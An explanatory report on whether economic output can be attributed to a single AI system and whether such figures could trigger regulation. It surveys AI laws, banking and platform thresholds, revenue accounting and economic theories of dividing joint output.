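# Can economic output be attributed to a single AI system, and could the figure trigger regulation?

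## What would it mean to attribute output to one AI system?

In economics, attribution means assigning a specific part of a joint result to one of the things that produced it. Economists have long tried to do this for land, machines and workers, and the same problem now arises for AI systems. An AI system is a deployed product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, that combines one or more trained networks, called models, with the software and tools around them. Attribution matters in practice because some laws, contracts and company policies take effect when an AI developer reaches a certain economic size, or when AI contributes a certain amount to a result. Anyone who writes or enforces the second kind of rule needs a way to separate the AI's contribution from that of the other people, equipment and data involved.

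Suppose a law firm buys an AI service, retrains its staff and reorganizes document review, in which lawyers read thousands of files to find the few that matter to a case. A year later the firm finishes twice as many cases. How much of the extra output did the AI system produce?

The firm is invented, but gains of that size have some support. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which upper-level law students completed legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. The tools raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of between 50% and 130%, a range that includes a doubling. But the students did single tasks, while a case contains many, and some of its delays, such as waiting for a court date, don't depend on how fast anyone drafts. The students also had no firm to reorganize. At the law firm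 BCLP, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*, lawyers were keen to use AI from the start, but the firm's limited capacity to vet tools, train people and set up governance slowed adoption. This other work, done by people and paid for separately, makes the question about the extra cases hard to answer.

### What counts as output

Output is what the firm produces, here finished cases. Revenue is the money clients pay for them, and profit is what remains of revenue after all costs, including wages. Value added is the value of what the firm produces minus the value of the goods and services it bought and used up in production, such as electricity, database subscriptions and the AI service itself. The firm uses value added to pay for labor, meaning the work of its people, and to reward the owners of its capital. Capital includes lasting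 equipment and software. Economists also count lasting investments without physical form, such as training and new ways of organizing work, which they call intangible capital.

These measures can move differently. Suppose the firm used to charge $10,000 a case, but clients know how much faster the work has become and bargain the price down to $6,000. The AI service costs $200,000 a year, and the wage bill is unchanged.

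| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases finished | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | +20% |
| Goods and services bought | $200,000 | $400,000 | +100% |
| Value added | $800,000 | $800,000 | none |
| Wages | $600,000 | $600,000 | none |
| Profit | $200,000 | $200,000 | none |

Output has doubled and revenue has risen by a fifth, but value added and profit have not changed. Most of the gain has gone to clients, who pay less per case, and the AI supplier has received its $200,000. Someone who looked only at the firm's profit would wrongly conclude that the AI system had no effect.

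A fall in price is plausible. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to law firms, says that 90% of legal spending still runs through hourly billing and that work that once took ten hours could, in theory, now take one. At $1,000 an hour, the bill would drop from $10,000 to $1,000 unless the firm raised its rates or changed how it charges. A vendor has reasons to make this drop sound dramatic, but the same arithmetic applies to any firm that bills by the hour, so an AI system can help such a firm produce more while earning less.

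### Volume, difference and credit

Even when people agree to count finished cases, they may want to know different things about them. Some want to know how much work passed through the system. If the AI service reviewed documents in 180 of the 200 cases, the answer is 90%, which an administrator can easily read from the usage logs. This figure measures volume, which can be large even when the contribution is trivial, as with the firm's email server, which probably handled all 200 cases.

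A harder question is how much more the firm produced because of the system. Answering it requires a counterfactual, which is what the firm would have produced with whatever it would have used instead. Suppose someone could rerun the year under every arrangement and count the cases each time.

| Cases finished | Old document review | Reorganized document review |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI service | 100 | 110 |
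| With the AI service | 120 | 200 |

The service adds 20 cases if the firm keeps its old way of working and 90 if it has reorganized. The service and the reorganization are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful, so the contribution of either depends on whether the other is already in place. If a rival's service would have brought the reorganized firm to 190 cases, then this particular system, as opposed to AI in general, made a difference of 10. The figures 20, 90 and 10 are all correct, each for a different counterfactual. A real firm never observes all the figures in the table. This one knows only its totals of 100 and 200 cases, recorded a year apart, and has to guess the rest.

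Asking what share of the credit the system deserves assumes that the shares add up to the total gain, but the differences in the table do not. The firm loses 90 cases if it removes only the AI service and 80 if it removes only the reorganization. Those losses add up to 170 cases, while the total gain was 100. Someone has to choose a rule for dividing the overlap. Game theorists have devised formal rules, but the partners could not determine which one to use by collecting more data about the firm.

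### Where one system ends and another begins

So far "the AI service" has been a single thing that a firm either has or lacks. Real products are messier.

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines AI systems and the models inside them separately. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. A downstream provider is a company that builds a model, its own or another company's, into a system. The law firm's supplier might well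 be a downstream provider that rents its model from another company. In that case, the output of the service and the output of the model are separate quantities, because the same model also runs inside many other products.

Frequent updates also make it hard to say what counts as one system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the way companies develop models makes it difficult to separate one from the next. They define a model by its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities, and treat everything the same provider does to it afterward as part of the same model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had moved through version 5.1 to version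 5.2 by November. Under the guidelines, these are one model if all three come from the same pre-training run and at least two if Anthropic started a new run along the way, which the version numbers do not show. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that developers adjust models and the surrounding software so often, while users change their habits, that an audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A yearly output figure for "the system" would therefore average over several somewhat different systems.

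A single model can also be offered as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable carries strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, whereas organizations have to apply for Mythos. A regulator would therefore count one system or two depending on whether it counted models or products.

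The reverse also happens in the same product family. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, a different and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when independent testers counted the substitute's answers, and dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. If testers with fixed questions and an answer key get different rankings depending on what they count as part of the system, an accountant working from a firm's case files is unlikely to do better.

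Some products are designed to use several companies' models. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, says its product breaks a request into sub-tasks, selects a model for each from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, then combines the outputs. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) says that models have different strengths and that using several makes a product more resilient. This resilience complicates attribution. If Harvey can send work to a second supplier whenever the first is unavailable, losing any one model would do the law firm little harm, even if that model normally does a third of the work.

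When many copies of a model each take part of a job, it is hard to say where one AI system ends, even within a single product. If twenty agents read files under one coordinating program, the work may continue with no loss after one agent is removed, because the others can pick up its files, but it may stop if the coordinator is removed. Even when an agent works alone, researchers measure the model together with its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects. The share of projects fully automated rose from 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, but the Center had also given the newer models stronger scaffolding, and how much of the rise came from each is unknown. Claude Opus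 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round of tests as Fable 5, so comparing those two models is fairer.

Finally, some copies go uncounted. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network for anyone to download. A law firm could run one on its own computers without paying anyone for a subscription or creating logs the developer could see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may not know the downstream impact of their models, especially open ones, and that governments may need other ways to monitor the market. Modified copies are even harder to trace. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most modifications use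 far less, so they don't give the regulator a new model provider to oversee.

### Triggers and the things they stand in for

A trigger is a rule that puts an obligation or action into effect when a stated condition is met. The threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which that happens. If a rule requires a company to file a safety report once its annual sales pass $500 million, the whole rule is the trigger and $500 million is the threshold. Several rules for AI companies already use economic figures of this kind.

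Legislators usually use sales as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot measure directly. The most common proxy in AI law so far has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, but uses it because it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Brundage and colleagues argue that proxies are often easier to administer and communicate, and that companies can predict whether a rule based on one will apply to them. They also use compute as an example of how a proxy can become less accurate. Early rules were based on the compute used for pre-training, but developers have since come to rely more on later stages of training and on giving a finished model more compute while it works on a problem. Pre-training compute therefore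 captures less of what makes a model capable than it used to.

Bommasani and colleagues add that a threshold sets a single cutoff, although risk mostly varies by degree. They advise policymakers to start by choosing a quantity that fits the rule's purpose. A trigger based on economic output could serve two purposes, and each calls for a different quantity.

The first is to limit danger. Output would then be a proxy for how capable a system is, or for how much of society has come to depend on it. European law offers some precedent for measuring dependence. In *Recital 111*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, legislators accepted that a model may pose systemic risk through its impact on the EU market "due to its reach", and listed the number of business and end users among the criteria. Output is a worse sign of dangerous capability. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards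 lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and described its cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest of any model in the world. It released Fable 5 to the general public. If output were counted by product, Fable would presumably cross a threshold long before Mythos did, although Mythos is the one that will help with a cyberattack technique. Counting by model would fix this problem, but would still miss a model that its developer has finished and not yet released, because it has no customers or sales.

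The other purpose is to share gains or losses, for instance by taxing unusually large AI profits or supporting workers whose jobs a system has replaced. Output is much closer to what matters here, and a figure that arrives a year late does less harm, since tax offices already work from last year's accounts. But the measurement has to be more precise. A safety regulator who wants to know which systems are in wide use could rely on volume, whereas a tax office billing the law firm's supplier would have to decide whether the system accounted for 180 cases, 90 or 10, and the supplier would have a strong incentive to argue for 10.

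## Which economic figures already trigger rules for AI companies?

The main AI laws in the United States and Europe set their thresholds using figures a company already has in its books or can easily count, such as its revenue, its number of business users or the computing power it used for training. Rules for banks and large online platforms work in much the same way. The clearest exception is a company policy, Anthropic's threshold for how far its models speed up its own research.

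### Two American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a developer can't stay below the revenue threshold by booking its sales through a sister company.

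All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only the large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company without a frontier model has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

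The $500 million doesn't have to come from AI, so Google would pass the revenue test on its advertising sales alone. Legislators used revenue to identify companies that can afford to comply, not to measure what an AI system contributes. They used compute to identify the dangerous models. The statute orders a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027, to ensure that the one containing the revenue test covers "well-resourced frontier developers". The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though its findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

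Using last year's revenue creates a lag. Suppose a developer starts selling in July and takes in $80 million a month. Its revenue for that calendar year is $480 million, so it stays in the lighter category for all of the next year, even though its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over twelve months) is already $960 million.

SB 53 does contain a test of contribution, but it applies to harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a frontier model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An official only has to decide whether the model's contribution was material, a yes-or-no question that is much easier to answer than what share of the damage the model caused.

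As amended, New York's RAISE Act defines large developers by the same $500 million revenue figure as California. The act originally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to change it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the changes on March 27, 2026. The amended law also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

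The switch matters most for a company that spends heavily and sells little. A startup that had raised several billion dollars and spent $300 million training one frontier model would have met New York's original test. Under the amended law, it stays out of the large category until its revenue is high enough. No company has had to comply with either version yet, because the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its future also depends partly on the federal government. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

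Training compute became the usual starting point for such laws because, when officials were writing the first of them in 2023, the most capable models were generally those that had used the most compute. Few companies could afford that much, so a high threshold exempted almost everyone else. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, whereas customers, sales and accidents all come later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU chose 10²⁵, a tenth as much. The European Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, goes further and questions whether compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating risk.

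### Reach in European law

Some wording in the EU's AI Act sounds much closer to economic output. The act's recitals and its binding definition of systemic risk both mention a model's reach. The definition covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act does not set out a way to calculate how much a model adds to the European economy.

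The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated after the July 2026 amendments, gives two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk category of the EU's AI Act. The model can have high-impact capabilities, which the Commission presumes once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. Or the Commission can designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

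Most of those criteria are technical. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the annex, lists the number of parameters, the data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results. The annex's other two criteria concern use. They are the number of registered end users, which has no threshold, and the model's impact on the EU market through its reach. The Commission presumes that impact when a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

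This is a loose count of customers. A business that opened an account and forgot about it seems to count as much as one that can't operate without the model. The law firm from the earlier example may not count at all if only its supplier has registered with the developer. A model that passes 10,000 also meets only one criterion, and the Commission would still have to decide about the model as a whole.

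It isn't entirely clear that reach alone would be enough to make a model a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Recital 111, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats high-impact capabilities and reach as alternatives, but the definition of systemic risk ties even risk that comes from reach to high-impact capabilities. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research center, argue for taking reach seriously because some risks, such as bias in a model's answers, become relevant when many people use the model. They propose measuring reach by the number of people using a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This measure suits the concern about bias, because a slightly slanted answer can do damage across millions of conversations even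 if it adds nothing to anyone's economic output.

The Commission has put little effort into these criteria so far. In an internal note from early 2026, it prioritized a review of the compute threshold and set the systemic-risk criteria aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the news service MLex, called the compute threshold outdated, expected tens of models to exceed it within months, and noted that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The July text still has the old number. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover (revenue) or €15 million. Turnover here affects the size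 of the fine but not who has to comply.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law for large online platforms, makes more use of economic figures. It imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper when it passes thresholds for both financial size and number of users.

| | AI Act, Annex XIII | Digital Markets Act |
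|---|---|---|
| Business users in the EU | 10,000 registered | 10,000 active in a year |
| End users in the EU | registered users, no threshold | 45 million active in a month |
| Size of the company | not a criterion | €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of three years, or a market value of €75 billion |
| Result | presumption of high market impact | presumption of gatekeeper status |

The platform must also operate in at least three member states and pass the user thresholds three years in a row. Legislators wanted evidence of a lasting position. A three-year wait is tolerable for a search engine or an app store, but an AI company can go from obscurity to hundreds of millions of users in less time. A company that meets the thresholds can contest the presumption, and after a market investigation, the Commission can also designate one that falls short. Under both laws, officials use the figures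 as a starting point and keep some discretion.

### How supervisors score banks

Bank supervisors have gone further than anyone in AI policy toward measuring how much an economy depends on one institution. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, scores banks to identify "global systemically important banks", whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The scores are based on size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity.

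For each measure, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. Each hundredth of a percent earns one point, so a bank with 4% of the sample's total exposures (roughly, loans, securities and other commitments) gets 400 points for size. The final score is the simple average of the five category scores. The following example uses an invented bank.

| Category | What supervisors measure | Bank's share | Points |
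|---|---|---|---|
| Size | total exposures | 4% | 400 |
| Interconnectedness | lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued | 2% | 200 |
| Substitutability | payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume | 3% | 300 |
| Complexity | privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value | 1% | 100 |
| Cross-border activity | foreign claims and liabilities | 2% | 200 |
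| **Score** | | | **240** |

The threshold is 130 points. A bank that scores between 130 and 229 must hold extra capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) equal to 1% of its risk-adjusted assets. A bank that scores 240 must hold 1.5%. The requirement keeps rising with the score, which avoids much of the problem with a single cutoff.

Substitutability is the most relevant category for AI because it concerns what would happen if a bank disappeared and others had to take over its work. Even after years of work and with detailed reports from every large bank, supervisors use a proxy for this. They add up the payments, custody and other services the bank provides and treat a large volume as a sign that it would be hard to replace. A bank with a big share of an easily replaced service can therefore score high, for the same reason that the law firm's email server looks important in the usage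 logs.

Researchers have found that some banks shrink the relevant positions at the end of the year, when supervisors measure them. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. AI developers near a threshold could presumably do something similar with user counts or sales.

### Two private triggers based on profit

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on OpenAI not having built artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this condition through the companies' own announcements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

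The charter's phrase compares AI systems with people but doesn't require the systems to have produced anything. It also doesn't specify which work is economically valuable or how much of it counts as "most". That is good enough for a mission statement, but a contract under which Microsoft could lose its rights needed a definition a judge could apply.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. According to documents it described, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, which the common shorthand "AGI means $100 billion in profit" leaves out. OpenAI could in principle have passed it before earning the money, by showing that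 its systems were capable of earning it. Earning $100 billion might not have been enough to pass, since a company with ordinary software and $5 billion of profit a year would earn that much in twenty years.

Of the triggers here, this one is the closest to attributed output. Applying it would have required forecasting profits under prices and competition that didn't yet exist, and separating the systems' contribution to those profits from that of OpenAI's sales staff, data centers and brand.

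In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. On April 27 the companies announced new terms. Microsoft would keep a license through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, as did The Verge. This is an inference from the announcement, but a natural one, since the terms now depend on calendar dates and a cap instead of AGI.

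The two companies had full access to the relevant accounts, but they still replaced the profit test with a panel of experts and then with fixed dates, and each change left less to argue about. This does not prove that the test failed because nobody could measure it, since the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through more partners.

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler profit trigger in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would promise in advance to donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, measured as a share of world economic output. World output is now above $100 trillion a year, so 1% of it is more than $1 trillion, which no company has ever made in annual profit. Such a threshold rises with the world economy, including any growth from AI.

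The clause can be applied without defining AGI or dividing credit, because it counts all of the company's profit, whatever the source. Profit suits a promise to share gains, but it would be a poor warning of danger, since a company that spends everything it earns on its next model reports no profit. Profit can also stay the same while output grows, as it did when the law firm in the earlier example doubled its output.

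### The argument over revenue

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has argued that revenue is the right threshold for AI laws. It has an obvious interest, because it invests in startups and a high revenue threshold would exempt most of them. But Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, point out a problem with using a model's cost instead, which is that more than one developer can contribute to it. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that another trained for $40 million, it is unclear whether the first developer's spending should count as $10 million or $50 million.

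Their example is a small model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made by training Meta's open Llama model on reasoning examples from one of its own models. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000. The research behind the examples probably cost millions, and counting all the related research at both companies would bring the total to nearly $1 billion. These are the two investors' own estimates, but a cost threshold would still be unworkable if they were off by a factor of ten. Revenue avoids the problem of deciding which costs to count, because every company already records what customers pay it. A company with high revenue can also afford lawyers and auditors.

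The argument is less convincing about where to set the threshold. Appenzeller and Perault criticize a Colorado proposal that would have used $5 million, and they mention more favorably a Texas proposal of $100 billion. According to figures Axios published in September and October 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have reached $100 billion, so a safety law with that threshold would have exempted both companies as well as startups.

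Like output figures, revenue misses a dangerous model that its developer has not yet released or gives away. Revenue is also an unreliable sign of who can pay for compliance. Appenzeller and Perault admit that substantial revenue can mislead when training is so expensive, while a startup with no sales may have billions from investors. Revenue can also fall as customers come to rely on a developer's systems more. If a developer halves its prices and sells 50% more, it loses a quarter of its revenue. These are strong objections to using revenue as the only test. They are weaker against SB 53, which applies a revenue test after a compute test and uses it only to decide which developers get the heavier duties.

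Even revenue figures depend on how sales are counted. On September 29, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) gave the figure as $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The difference came from the method of counting sales through partners, such as cloud companies that offer an AI developer's models to their own clients.

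Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net reporting. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

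Both methods comply with American accounting rules. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the choice depends on whether a company is the principal in the sale or only an agent. The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

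How companies count revenue can change which one looks bigger. In early September, Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to exceed $65 billion, compared with $50 billion for OpenAI by OpenAI's own method. OpenAI's figure would be nearly $70 billion by Anthropic's method, so OpenAI may have been ahead, although the figures are some weeks apart.

The difference has no effect under SB 53 or the RAISE Act for companies this large, since both companies are about a hundred times over the threshold. But it could determine whether a smaller developer is covered. A developer that sells $600 million of AI services through cloud companies, which keep a fifth, would be over the threshold as a principal, with $600 million of revenue, and under it as an agent, with $480 million. SB 53 sets its threshold in "gross revenues", but its list of definitions doesn't include that term, so the developer could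 argue for the lower figure.

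## Can output made jointly be divided among the things that made it?

A threshold on an AI system's contribution would require someone to divide the law firm's 200 cases among the AI service, the lawyers and the new way of reviewing documents, and it isn't obvious that such a division exists. A revenue threshold avoids this problem because regulators can apply it without knowing what produced the revenue.

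In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But suppose one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying. Lewontin thought it made no sense to work out who did more by comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each of them a quantity of a single result, so we can't say, for example, how many inches of a plant's height came from water and how many from fertilizer.

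Lewontin was writing about genes and environment. Researchers couldn't divide one person's height between the two, so they used a statistical method called analysis of variance to divide the differences in height across a population. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. The same problem arises with the law firm, whose AI service added 20 cases under the old document review and 90 under the reorganized one. In an industry of otherwise identical firms using the same software, the service would add an average of 27 cases per firm if one firm in ten had reorganized, and 83 if nine in ten had.

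Lewontin allowed an exception only when each cause has the same effect whatever the others are doing. Two bricklayers at opposite ends of a wall come close to meeting this condition, but an AI service and the lawyers who check its work do not.

### Crediting each input with its last unit

Nineteenth-century economists faced a version of this problem when they tried to explain wages, rent and interest. Several of them answered it with the idea of marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input when all other inputs are held fixed. For example, a farmer who can't say what share of the harvest the land produced can still find out how much one more acre would add.

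In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), John Bates Clark tried to separate what labor produces from what everything else produces. He argued that under perfectly free competition, a worker's pay tends to equal what the last worker hired adds to output. Workers of the same kind are interchangeable, so a firm that loses any one of them loses only that amount. Clark therefore credited each worker with that amount, and the whole workforce with that amount times the number of workers.

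In *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* (1894), Philip Wicksteed expressed each input's share of output as its marginal product multiplied by the quantity in use.

Suppose a firm's output depends on AI services (A) and labor (L) as follows:

Q = A^0.3 × L^0.7

The firm uses 100 units each of AI services and labor to produce 100 units of output. Its production function is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use because its exponents are easy to interpret. Zeytoon-Nejad (2025) explains in *Backward Growth Accounting* that each exponent equals the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of that input. Here the exponents are 0.3 for AI services and 0.7 for labor, so one more unit of AI services, a 1% increase, adds about 0.3 units of output, and one more unit of labor adds about 0.7. Multiplying each figure by 100 units gives AI services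 a share of 30 and labor a share of 70.

The exponents are invented, but the result looks like what a regulator would want, because the shares are definite and add up to the whole output.

Clark also argued that the shares were just, because free competition gives every producer the wealth it creates. Fiorito and Vatiero, in *On John Bates Clark*, document that economists of nearly every school attacked this moral claim, including some whose economics was close to Clark's. Clark reasoned about an economy in which the amounts of labor and capital, production methods and consumers' wants had all stopped changing. He expected the real economy to fluctuate around that state as waves do around sea level. That is hard to assume of AI services, which changed in kind several times in 2026 alone.

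### Why the shares add up, and when they don't

The shares in the example add up to 100 because the function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input exactly doubles output. The general result is Euler's theorem. Suppose that multiplying all inputs by any number t multiplies output by t:

Q(tA, tL) = t × Q(A, L)

Then

A × ∂Q/∂A + L × ∂Q/∂L = Q

where ∂Q/∂A and ∂Q/∂L are the marginal products of AI services and labor. To prove this, differentiate both sides of the first equation with respect to t and then set t equal to 1.

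Wicksteed reached the same result with a longer argument. If a firm increases every input by a small proportion n, output also rises by n, and the total rise is the sum of the small rises due to each input. Dividing by n shows that the inputs' shares add up to the whole output. Flux, in *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed's Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws* (1894), pointed out that this was Euler's equation and thought it too well known to need proof. Flux also stated the assumption of constant returns, which earlier writers on rent had tended to leave unspoken.

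Without constant returns, the shares no longer match the output. The following table changes the exponents and keeps output at 100.

| Exponent on AI services | Exponent on labor | AI share | Labor share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

In the second row, doubling both inputs more than doubles output, and the shares add up to 20 units more than total output. In the third row, doubling both inputs less than doubles output, and the shares add up to 20 units less than total output. *Economic essays*, a volume in Clark's honor, makes the same point about the old complaint that marginal products count some output twice. Wicksteed and C. W. Cobb, the Cobb of Cobb-Douglas, had used Euler's theorem to refute that complaint, but the refutation works only when output grows in proportion to the inputs.

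The shares add up, approximately, for a small firm among many competitors. Doubling the land, seed and labor doubles the wheat, but a firm cares about what the wheat is worth, and a firm that supplies most of a market pushes the price down when it sells more. Wicksteed said he had not shown that the rule holds for "industries concentrated in a few hands", a description that fits frontier AI.

A second reason to doubt constant returns for AI developers is that AI systems cost a lot to develop and little to replicate, which makes increasing returns possible (Zeytoon-Nejad 2026, *AI and the Economy*). If a developer can serve twice as many customers with twice the servers and twice the staff, using the same model, then Euler's theorem applies to the servers and staff alone. Shares based on their marginal products add up to the entire output, so nothing is left for the model, even though the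 servers and staff would produce nothing without it.

The model also comes as a single piece, so a developer can't run 1% less of it and measure the change in output. Wicksteed saw this difficulty with "an enormous engine" or a business leader hired by the year, and admitted that such large units make the marginal product indeterminate in practice. One could estimate the marginal product of queries, because a customer can buy 1% fewer of them, but a rule that applies to a model needs a figure for the whole model.

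### Taking an input away

Another approach is to measure an input's removal value, which is the output the firm would lose if that input disappeared. In the running example, output without AI services is 0^0.3 × 100^0.7 = 0, and output without labor is also zero. Each input therefore has a removal value of 100, and the two values add up to 200, even though the firm produces only 100.

The same formula attributes 30 to AI services by marginal product and 100 by removal. The figures differ because each unit of AI services adds more to output when fewer units remain.

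| Cut in AI services | Loss if every unit were worth 0.3 | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 15 | 18.8 |
| 90% | 27 | 49.9 |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74.9 |
| 100% | 30 | 100 |

The last row is an extreme case, since real firms operated before they had AI. The reorganized law firm would still have finished 110 of its 200 cases without it. But even when a firm can produce some output without AI, removal values can add up to more than the total output.

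The Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser showed this in *Natural Value* (1889), where he criticized Carl Menger for valuing each input by what its owner would lose without it. Wieser imagined three inputs that produce 10 together, each of which could instead add 3 to production elsewhere. An owner who loses one input loses the 10 but gets 6 back by moving the other two, for a net loss of 4. The same is true of each input, so by Menger's method the three are worth 12 in a combination that produces 10. Wieser argued that removing one input also deprives the others of part of their effect, so the method counts that shared loss once for each input.

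Wieser also objected that, under removal value, two owners with identical businesses would value the same input differently if one had a better backup plan. He thought this was plainly wrong as a way to value what each owner has. Removal value is a poor way to divide output, but it is a good way to describe what is at stake in an outage, which is what matters to a regulator worried about dependence. A hospital that can switch to a second AI supplier within hours depends less on the first than a hospital that can't, even if both use it equally.
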